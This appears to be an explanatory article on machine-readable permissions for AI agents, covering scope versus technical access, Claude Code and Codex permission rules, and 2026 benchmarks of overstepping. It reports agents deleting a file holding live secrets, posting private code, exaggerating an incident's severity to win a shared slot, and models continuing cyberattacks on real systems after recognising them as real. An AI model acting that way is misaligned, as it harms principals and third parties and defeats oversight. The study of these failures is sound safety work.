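# Machine-readable permissions for AI agents and what they leave to be inferred

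## What does it mean to state permissions for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search files, run commands, send email or edit a calendar, whereas a plain chatbot can only answer. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, who may limit what it does. Principals increasingly put these limits in writing so that the agent doesn't have to guess them, using rule files for coding agents, access tokens, permissions attached to protocol messages and formal policy languages. A *declared policy* is a set of permissions in a form that software can check.

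The model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, turns that text into action. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes the harness as the layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with a final message or with a *tool call*, a request that the harness perform an action such as running a command. The harness performs the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

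A principal can therefore place a limit in the prompt, where it may change which tool calls the model requests. The principal can also place a limit in the harness, which can block a requested call before it runs, regardless of what the model has read.

### "Free up my Friday afternoon"

A made-up case shows how much a principal leaves unsaid. Dana manages a small team. Her AI agent can read and edit the team's shared calendar and read and send mail from her account. On Wednesday she types "free up my Friday afternoon". The calendar has four entries for that time: a project review that her colleague Tomas arranged for seven people, a one-to-one that Dana arranged with a new employee, a call with a customer, and a dentist's appointment.

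Dana has not told the agent whether to decline the review or cancel it. Declining would only remove her from Tomas's meeting, while cancelling would remove the meeting from seven calendars. She also hasn't said whether the agent may write to the customer in her name, or what reason it may give. If it invented a scheduling conflict, it would be lying in her name. Deleting an entry from this calendar permanently erases its notes and attendee list, whereas a moved entry can always be moved back. The dentist appointment may also be why she wants the afternoon free. The agent could look for clues in her mailbox, but she hasn't said whether it may read her mail for that purpose.

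Dana had good reason not to spell all this out. Doing so would take her longer than clearing the afternoon herself, and a human assistant who had worked for her for years would get most of it right. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute the difficulty to how the work is divided. The user gives a goal and the agent picks the operations, so permission for one way of reaching the goal does not necessarily cover another. Declining, moving and deleting all leave Dana free on Friday, but they affect everyone else differently.

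Suppose she now writes a policy with three rules. The agent may change or delete events that Dana created. It may decline any invitation, but may not delete an event that someone else created. It must ask before it sends mail outside the company. These rules deal with Tomas's review and the customer, but they also let the agent permanently delete the one-to-one with the new employee without telling her or the employee.

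### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's *technical permission* covers whatever the system does not prevent it from doing, while its *delegated scope* covers what the principal has authorised it to do, whether or not software enforces that limit. The shared calendar accepts edits from every team member's account, so before Dana wrote her rules, the assistant could delete Tomas's review meeting, although nobody had authorised it to. Deleting the meeting would be an *out-of-scope action* even if Tomas had been about to cancel it.

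*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) formally distinguishes the set of actions that the harness permits, $P$, from the set that the instructions assign, $D$, with $D \subseteq P$. A violation is an action in $P \setminus D$, permitted but not assigned, that changes the state of something. Similarly, if an engineer with access to live systems restarts another team's service unasked, it is an incident even though the engineer's access allowed it. Kanchi expects the gap to last because organisations grant permissions by role and revise them slowly, while they assign work by task and reassign it hourly. For example, an agent whose ticket covers one release may have an account that can cancel any job in the software project. Kanchi concludes that least privilege for each task is unachievable at scale. This may be too strong, since Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that issue credentials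 for a single task, but it fits the broad accounts that many agents now use.

Kanchi defines $D$ as a part of $P$, so the formula leaves out the opposite case, in which an agent has the scope but lacks the means. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to move the one-to-one to Monday and book a room, but the booking system rejects requests from the assistant's account. Zhou and Zhang allow for this case, since in their account software may block operations that the policy permits, which prevents useful work but breaks no restriction. The agent might then look for a workaround, such as emailing a colleague to book the room, but it would also have to guess whether Dana would mind.

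An agent can stay within its scope and still do harm. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two agents each own an incident in a security team's queue, and both need the same escalation slot to meet their deadlines. Each agent receives a written record of what it owns. When nothing enforced that record, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 episodes, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. Kanchi then added a monitor that refuses any action on a resource outside the caller's assignment, and both figures fell to zero. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Agents did this a handful of times under Kanchi's defences, and in one episode, where a second model replaced the fixed monitor, the other agent missed its deadline as a result. Similarly, Dana may well have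 authorised her assistant to send an apology, but that permission doesn't ensure that the excuse in it is true.

### Rules for the harness and rules for the agent

A rule can bind an agent without the agent ever seeing it, and an agent can see a rule that nothing enforces. A rule is *legible to the agent* if it stands where the model can read it before it acts. Dana's ban on deleting other people's events could take any of these forms:

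| | The agent can read the rule | The agent cannot read the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Software enforces it** | The harness blocks the deletion, and the prompt includes the rule | The harness blocks the deletion, and the agent finds out when it tries |
| **Nothing enforces it** | The prompt includes the rule, but the calendar would accept the deletion | Dana has the rule in her head, or in a staff handbook that the agent never opens |

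Codex both enforces permissions and tells the model about them. As Bolin explains, the harness runs the model's shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and adds a message to the prompt describing which folders the agent can write to, whether it has network access, and when it should ask the user. If the user changes the settings partway through, the harness adds a new message. The description covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so an accurate description of the sandbox may still omit some of what the agent can do.

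In Anthropic's permission system for Claude Code, a user can forbid a pattern of commands, such as every command that begins with `rm`, which deletes files. The tool stays visible to the model, and the harness blocks any matching call the model attempts. The rule is enforced, but the model isn't told about it, at least until the first refusal. If a rule forbids a whole tool, the harness hides the tool from the model, so the model can't attempt to use it. But because the model isn't told that the tool is forbidden, it has no reason to avoid reaching the same end with another tool.

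At the start of every session, Claude Code also loads a file named CLAUDE.md, in which users write standing instructions in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* calls the contents "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. Users who need to block an action regardless of what the model decides should instead write a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call. Kanchi's ownership records were likewise readable but unenforced, and the 27 episodes show that models can disregard such records under competitive pressure, although two newer Claude models never did so in Kanchi's tests.

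Most limits that are neither enforced nor legible to the agent were never written down, but some written limits have the same problem. For example, Claude Code strips block comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model. A prohibition inside such a comment is not enforced, and the model will not see it unless it opens the file itself.

Legibility lets an agent that has read Dana's rule decline the review straight away, without trying to delete it. Enforcement stops the agent from deleting the review even if it misreads the rule or a stranger's email tricks it. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues firmly favor enforcement, arguing that agents interpret instructions loosely and restrictions most loosely of all. They base this claim on experience and offer no measurements.

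### Older ideas about protection

Much of the vocabulary of declared policies comes from the shared computers of the 1970s. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described access control as a table called the *access matrix*. Each row stands for a domain, meaning a context in which a program runs with certain powers, and each column stands for a protected object, such as a file. Each cell holds the domain's access attributes for that object, such as "read" and "write". Most cells are empty, so a system seldom stores the whole table. It can instead store a list with each domain of the objects that domain may use, and the entries in this list are called *capabilities*. Or it can store a list with each object of who may use it, called an *access control list*.

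In Lampson's scheme, the underlying system attaches no meaning to any attribute except "owner", and the program that manages the files determines what "write" means. This causes a problem for Dana because, if the cell for her assistant and the team calendar contains "write", the assistant may decline, move and delete events unless somebody has split the attribute beforehand.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing systems that protect information. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage from an accident or an error. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. They favor refusal because people quickly notice when a designer forgets to grant access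 and the system turns away a legitimate user, but may not notice when a designer forgets to forbid access and the system lets the wrong user in. The designer of a large system will overlook some objects, so it is safer for the system to refuse access to them by default.

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. Bucci and colleagues point out that conventional software specifies its steps in advance, while an agent works them out as it goes, so the smallest sufficient set of permissions keeps changing. Zhou and Zhang add that this set depends on the plan. An agent can clear Dana's afternoon by declining invitations, which requires only permission to respond to them, or by rearranging every meeting, which requires permission to view seven people's calendars and send mail. A system that starts from the second plan can grant only the permissions that plan needs and still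 give the agent far more than the task needs.

A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses one party's authority while acting for another. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code, had a licence to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because the compiler's licence covered that directory. The compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using.

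Hardy considers making the compiler check for forbidden names but finds no version that works. The directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the compiler's code, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and some users might have good reason to write there. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to a particular object. They also use "principal" for any entity that receives an authorisation, so an agent could be one by their definition. Under Hardy's scheme, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

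Dana's assistant is a deputy too. If Tomas emails her "please clear everything on Friday", the agent reads his request in her mailbox and could carry it out with her authority. Separate tickets for separate sources would help, but they would not settle the original request. The programmers of Hardy's compiler knew which authority each operation should use, and the compiler lacked only a way to express it. The assistant, however, could have a valid ticket for the Friday one-to-one and still lack the information to tell whether Dana wants it cleared.

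### Removed or relocated?

One answer is that stating permissions removes the need to infer what the principal wants. If the principal withholds a permission, the agent's guess about it no longer matters. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, an agent that checks a bank balance but lacks permission to spend the money cannot spend it, however it interprets its instructions. On this view, inference is a stopgap, and each rule the principal writes reduces the need for it.

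The other answer is that somebody must still infer what the user permits, only earlier and in a different place. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will make errors if they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different specification language. Zhou and Zhang distinguish whether a policy captures what the user permits from whether the software enforces that policy. Their formal test of enforcement takes the approved policy as given, so software can pass it perfectly with the wrong policy. Software enforcing Dana's rules would pass even if the agent deleted her meeting with the new employee. That meeting falls into a *gap*, a case that the declared policy either doesn't cover or gets wrong. For cases the policy doesn't cover, the system needs a *default*, which could be to allow the action, deny it, ask a person or ask another model. Whoever sets the default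 is guessing what Dana would want in cases that neither of them has thought of.

These answers imply different failures. If stating permissions removes the inference problem, agents with written policies should seldom go wrong, and the remaining errors should come from weak enforcement. If it moves the problem elsewhere, errors should come from how policies are written, what they omit and what they allow or forbid by default, even when the software enforces every rule exactly.

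## How well do agents guess limits that nobody stated?

Nobody would need to write permissions down if agents could reliably work out what their principals would allow. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how far agents fall short of this. Each one gives agents ordinary tasks in which unwanted actions are technically possible, and measures how often the agents take them.

### AuthorizationBench

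Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the broadest of these benchmarks, AuthorizationBench, which they describe in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its principal had asked for, drawing on forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into an *authorization contract* $\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$, where $I$ is the principal's instruction, $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of completion criteria, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a list of out-of-authorization actions. A run completes the task if it meets any criterion in $\mathcal{C}$, and it oversteps if it contains any action in $\mathcal{O}$. The two are judged separately, so an agent can overstep whether or not it completes the task.

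In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it also uses the principal's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The agent has overstepped, because the principal never authorised it to post.

Zhang and colleagues added 242 tasks by varying the setting of a case, the harm that overstepping would do, or the pressure on the agent to overstep, one at a time. This brought the total to 286, across ten domains such as healthcare, travel and software. The agent never sees $\mathcal{O}$, and nothing it can read is supposed to reveal the limit. It is able to take the forbidden actions, but never needs them to finish the task. It can also contact a simulated principal, played by another model, which refuses out-of-scope proposals but offers no unprompted information.

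Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Across these 24 configurations, the agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Configurations that finished more tasks did not overstep less often. The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three.

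The 19.2% rate is more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often a particular user's agent will overstep. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them, because every task is derived from a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, and every task puts some pressure on the agent to go wrong again. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure comes from malicious text that a third party planted, so some of these failures are closer to being fooled than to guessing badly. On the other hand, the count misses any overstepping that is not among the actions listed in $\mathcal{O}$.

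### What changes the rate

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes remained statistically significant after correction for testing four models. Longer work may also give an agent more chances to overstep. In one high-effort run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps.

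Agents were not clearly more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would cause a safety or privacy harm, such as losing data or exposing someone's medical details. Agents overstepped at a rate of 17.9% with such harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. Ordinary pressure could be an urgent item next to the assigned work, a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or a colleague without authority who argues that the action would be fine. In an attack, planted text commands the forbidden action or forges an approval for it. Across 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack ($p = 0.002$), and the difference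 was in the same direction for all four models. The study didn't test why, but one likely reason is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas an urgent email next to the assigned one looks like part of the job.

Agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the principal. They asked a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. It doesn't prove that asking helps, since agents may ask more in tasks where the limit is easy to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overstep, every question came after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. The simulated principal also had a fixed intention and never tired of questions, unlike many real principals.

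### Vague requests to coding agents

AuthorizationBench tests many kinds of pressure but doesn't systematically vary how much the principal says. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. They wrote 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, each with one correct action. They worded each task in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts, and kept the files, tools and correct action the same. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how uniquely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without asking for confirmation before each command. The models were small or older, and included Claude Haiku 4.5.

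The agents violated at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the configuration. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but those shares are 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often did nothing.

Vagueness about the target reduced accuracy the most. When the prompt named one specific object, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Vagueness about the intended action had a smaller effect, lowering that share from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible damage barely affected how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through shared or live systems, which fits the small effect of harm in AuthorizationBench.

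The 8.6% needs careful interpretation because, at the vaguest level, the prompt refers to something like "the old one" when several objects fit. An agent can't infer which object the user means, so it can act only by guessing. Ji and colleagues are therefore measuring how willing agents are to guess as well as how well they read intentions. The models differed widely in how often they asked the user a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7% of its runs.

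*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes more cases in which the agent could have worked out the limit. In one, a user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are trash and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

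The benchmark has 500 such scenarios, and Qu and colleagues ran them about 7,500 times across 15 combinations of four coding harnesses and six models. For each scenario they defined "traps", which are out-of-scope actions that a program could detect afterwards, and they counted a run as overeager if the agent took at least one of these actions. The rate of overeager runs ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. These figures are not purely about unstated limits, because about a third of the prompts state what is out of scope. Stating it lowered the rate only slightly across the full set.

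The harness made more difference than the model. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues. Asking apparently did little to reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than Claude Code did. But the harness barely mattered in AuthorizationBench, where OpenHands averaged 18.1% and the other two harnesses averaged 19.6% and 19.7%. Zhang and colleagues made the principal reachable in all three harnesses, which may be why most of the gap disappeared.

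The rate also depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark of coding agents, reports overeager behavior in 19.51% of benign tasks. SNARE adapts its scenarios to provoke this behavior, so the closeness of its rate to the AuthorizationBench figure means little.

### Who decides what the user authorised?

When the principal has not stated a limit, the researchers have to supply one. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the original case, in which an outside source had treated the agent's action as excessive. Language models then drafted the contracts and tasks, and two people reviewed 35 of the 286. Ji and colleagues wrote their limits by hand, listing what the agent should and should not change in each task. They based the tasks on documented incidents and tool behavior, but they concede that some boundaries are debatable. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario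 only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. This shows that caution helps an agent avoid the traps, but not that a user would object to every action that sets one off.

The researchers also compared their automated verdicts with human ones, but these checks are weaker than they look. In AuthorizationBench, a model reads the log of each run and looks for actions on the forbidden list. It agreed with a human on 97 of 100 runs, which suggests that listed actions are easy to recognise but is little evidence that the list is right. In one of the three disputed runs, the principal had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went beyond the request, and the model did not.

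Qu and colleagues asked two people to label 50 runs, of which their program had flagged 25. One person flagged 15 and the other 19, even though both could see the program's results. The researchers trace the program's false alarms to a single type of scenario, and in a repeat of the experiment that type also had the highest overeager rate in both Claude Code and Codex. Some of the overeagerness they report may therefore be false alarms.

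In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. They chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement on whether the agent should act was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

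Each of twelve pairs of scenarios presents the same action after two different requests, one that covers the action and one that is narrower. For example, the agent edits a calendar entry after the user has told it to move a meeting, or after the user has only asked it to look for conflicts and report them. In 8 of the 12 scenarios where nobody had requested the action, most students still said "act". The ten models that Pochampally tested were much stricter. When the request no longer covered the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of students' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%.

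So models can recognise that nobody asked for an action, at least when they are shown the action and asked to judge it. They were less cautious when Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often than it had chosen to ask permission when judging, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differ in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but failing to recognise limits is probably not the whole problem.

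A careful person would often have known the limits in these benchmarks. They would look inside `.env.old` before deleting it, and would not post private code to a forum from someone else's account. If told to delete "the old one" when several objects fit, they would know that the instruction was unclear, but not which object the user meant. Careful people could disagree about whether to send the booking agent the venue as well as the dates. Better inference could prevent the deleted file and the forum post, but it couldn't pick the right object when only the user knows which one it is. It also couldn't settle whether to share the venue if the principal has never thought about it, and in that case the principal couldn't yet write the rule down either.

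### An evaluation that reached real systems

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes agents that assumed every system they could reach was in scope. In these evaluations, a Claude model has to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it set no limits on where to look. Because of a misconfiguration, they did have internet access. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic attributed this to Claude's mistaken belief that anything it could reach was meant to be part of the exercise.

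The prompt's false statement contributed to this mistake, but the models later saw evidence against it and responded in different ways. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic thinks that a human participant would probably have realised that it was not a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic also thinks that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

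In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revised the company's earlier explanation by adding two failures of the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic later counted four incidents. It also conceded, in a passage quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of the model's own statements. It is therefore unclear how much of the behaviour came from a wrong guess about scope. A clearer policy can correct such a guess, but it may do less to stop a model that recognises a real target and carries on.

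## How do permission rules in coding agents work?

Claude Code and Codex both let users write a policy that the harness enforces. Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce the design of such systems to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? Claude Code handles both mainly through one set of rules, while Codex has a separate setting for each.

### Allow, ask and deny in Claude Code

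A rule in Claude Code consists of a tool's name and, optionally, a pattern in parentheses. The Bash tool runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The rule `Bash` covers every command, while `Bash(npm run *)` covers only commands that begin with `npm run`, because the asterisk stands for any text. `Read(./.env)` covers reading a single file, `.env`, which often holds passwords. A space before the asterisk can change what a rule covers. In an example from Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, a different program, while `Bash(ls*)` matches both.

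Each rule goes on one of three lists. If a call matches an allow rule, the harness runs it without asking. If it matches an ask rule, the harness asks the user first, and if it matches a deny rule, the harness blocks it. Suppose the developers of a website give their agent these rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git push origin docs)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git commit *)"],
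    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

The program `npm` runs the project's scripts and installs other people's code. The program `git` records versions of the project, and `git push` sends them to a shared server. The developers want the agent to run scripts freely and to ask before it records a version. They want it to send the server only the documentation, which they keep in a branch called `docs`.

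The harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If the agent requests `npm run test`, the command matches only an allow rule, so it runs.

The harness blocks `git push origin docs`, even though the developers wrote an allow rule for exactly this command, because it checks the deny list first and `git push *` matches. Anthropic warns that a more specific rule gets no priority, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The developers would have to replace the broad deny rule with narrower ones or put the check in a hook. File rules do have a notation for exceptions, but the exception must be on the deny list itself. A deny list can forbid reading all `.env` files with `Read(*.env)` and then exempt one with `Read(!sample.env)`.

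If the agent requests `npm install chart-kit`, which would download someone else's code, no rule matches, and what happens by default depends on a separate setting. The developers may have assumed that `npm run *` covered this command, or they may never have thought about it.

An agent can also chain commands. Claude Code splits `npm run build && git commit -m "New menu"` into its two parts and asks the user, because the second part matches an ask rule. A chain runs without a prompt only if each part would run without one on its own, and one forbidden part blocks the whole chain.

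### The mode decides what the rules leave open

The separate setting is the *permission mode*. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which determine what happens to the unmatched command:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | `npm install chart-kit` |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The harness asks the user |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, editing, and common file commands inside the project | The harness asks the user |
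| `plan` | Reading and approved exploratory commands, but no edits until the user accepts a plan | A second model decides, or the harness asks the user |
| `auto` | Whatever a second model does not block | The second model decides |
| `dontAsk` | Only what the user has approved in advance | The harness refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | The command runs |

Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor normally start in auto mode, according to Anthropic. Scripted sessions start in Manual mode. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the harness refuses any action that requires one, unless the script's author has set up another way to approve it. If developers don't choose a mode, Anthropic's defaults can therefore result in a model deciding whether to allow `npm install` in an interactive session and the harness refusing it in a scripted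 one, even with the same rule file.

Anthropic has also built some permission rules into Claude Code. In every mode, Claude Code generally runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without a prompt. Users can't edit this set, but they can add a rule that requires a prompt for one of its commands. No allow rule can approve a command that deletes the user's entire home folder.

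According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the harness applies the deny rules first, then the mode, then the allow rules. Deny rules therefore still hold in `bypassPermissions`, but allow rules have no effect there because the mode has already approved everything the deny rules let through. However, a user can install an add-on, which Anthropic calls a mod, that approves calls a deny rule would refuse. By default, the mod cannot do this if the machine has settings from an organisation or the user has signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

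### Rules from several files

A session usually combines rules from several places. Anthropic ranks the sources of settings in five levels, from highest to lowest:

1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its members
2. settings that the user passes when starting the program
3. the user's private settings for one project
4. the settings that a team shares within the project
5. the user's settings for all projects

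For most settings, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that has one. But it merges lists of permissions across levels, so a deny rule at any level blocks a call even if another level allows it. An allow rule in the private file of one of the website's developers can't lift the team's ban on `git push`, and the team can't lift a ban that the developer has set personally. Anyone who reads a deny rule can therefore rely on it without checking for allow rules elsewhere, but an allow rule may have no effect because of a deny rule in a file its author has never seen.

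When somebody else's project comes with permission rules, Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules immediately, because they only restrict the agent. It applies the allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them.

Users also create allow rules without opening a settings file. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule in the private project file. For `npm test`, the prompt offers the pattern `npm test *`, which also covers any options the agent adds later. The prompt shows this pattern, but the user has seen only one of the commands it will allow.

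An organisation can block all of these sources. The sample file in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* forbids reading `.env` and a folder of secrets, disables `bypassPermissions`, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects. However, managed settings can come from more than one place, such as an online console or a file on each machine, and these don't merge by default. Claude Code uses the highest-ranked managed source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of the others' contents, so a deny rule in the file could stop working when an administrator sets something unrelated in the console. Claude Code doesn't warn anyone about this, although its status command lists the sources it skipped.

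### Codex's sandbox and approval policy

Codex separates what the agent can do from when it must ask. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the operating system enforces the sandbox on every program that a command starts, including `git` and test runners. The sandbox has three common modes. In `read-only`, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, it can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the sandbox.

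The *approval policy* also has three common values. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks for approval before it runs any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under `never` it doesn't ask at all. Approval requests go to the user unless a setting sends them to a reviewing model.

Users can change the sandbox mode and the approval policy independently. If the sandbox is in `workspace-write` and the agent wants to run an unfamiliar script that touches only project files, Codex asks first under `untrusted` but runs the script straight away under `on-request` or `never`. If the script needs the network, Codex asks for permission under `on-request`, while under `never` the script runs without a connection. Combining `read-only` with `never` gives an agent that can only read and never asks for approval.

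OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends `workspace-write` and `on-request` for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. It recommends `read-only` for other folders, presumably because a bad edit there is harder to undo. Network access is off by default.

Under the recommended settings, Codex handles the website's three commands sensibly without any rules. It runs `npm run test` without asking for approval, provided that the tests write only inside the project and don't need the network. The other two commands need the network, so Codex asks first. Nobody had to foresee `npm install`, because the sandbox responds to what a command tries to do, not to its name. But Codex also asks about pushing to `docs`, which the developers wanted to allow.

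The user can let Codex write to additional folders, called *writable roots*. Some subfolders in each root stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.codex`, which can hold Codex's own configuration. The agent therefore can't loosen its own rules with an ordinary edit. The `git commit` command, which records a version, writes to `.git`, so it also has to run outside the sandbox.

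The sandbox sets the agent's technical permission, and the approval policy determines when the agent can ask for more. Neither records the delegated scope. If a user asks Codex to fix a typo on one page, `workspace-write` lets it rewrite every page of the site without asking. In the study of overeager coding agents, Claude Code deleted `.env.old` from a folder that the user had asked it to clean up. A `workspace-write` sandbox around that folder would have allowed the deletion.

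### Exceptions to the sandbox

If the developers want Codex to push documentation without a question, they can write a rule for that command instead of opening the network to everything. These rules, which OpenAI still labels experimental, govern commands that run outside the sandbox:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push", "origin", "docs"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["git push origin docs"],
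    not_match = ["git push origin main"],
)
```

As OpenAI's *Rules* explains, Codex treats a command as a list of words and checks whether the list begins with the rule's pattern. Each rule's decision can be `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`, and Codex applies the strictest if several rules match. If the developers added a rule forbidding everything that begins with `git push`, it would override the exception for `docs`, just as in Claude Code. The last two lines of the rule are examples that Codex tests against the pattern when it loads the file. These tests catch a pattern that doesn't do what its author meant, but only for commands the author thought of.

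OpenAI also provides a command that shows how a rule file would treat a given request. The command returns an empty list if no rule matches, and Zakaria notes in a guide to adding rules that the normal approval policy then applies. So the rule file doesn't cover every case either, but the sandbox still limits what an unmatched command can do.

A broad exception can undo much of the sandbox's protection. OpenAI advises users to allow precise prefixes such as `["cargo", "test"]`, which runs a Rust project's tests, and to avoid broad ones such as `["python"]`. Python runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows it outside the sandbox allows almost anything.

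Codex also has a newer system in beta, *permission profiles*, which users can choose instead of the older sandbox settings. A profile lists the folders and files that commands may read or write and the network addresses they may contact. In an example from OpenAI's *Permissions*, one entry denies access to the user's `Documents` folder and another allows writing to a `codex` folder inside it. The more specific entry wins, so Codex can write to the inner folder. In Claude Code, the broader denial would win. For network addresses, a denial in a Codex profile always overrides an allowance.

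If deny rules always override allow rules, nobody can weaken a prohibition by adding a permission, but forbidding everything except one thing is awkward. If more specific rules override broader ones, exceptions are easy to write, but a reader has to check the narrower rules before relying on a broad prohibition. A principal who knows exactly what they want can still write the wrong policy by assuming that two systems resolve conflicts the same way.

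### What the model is told

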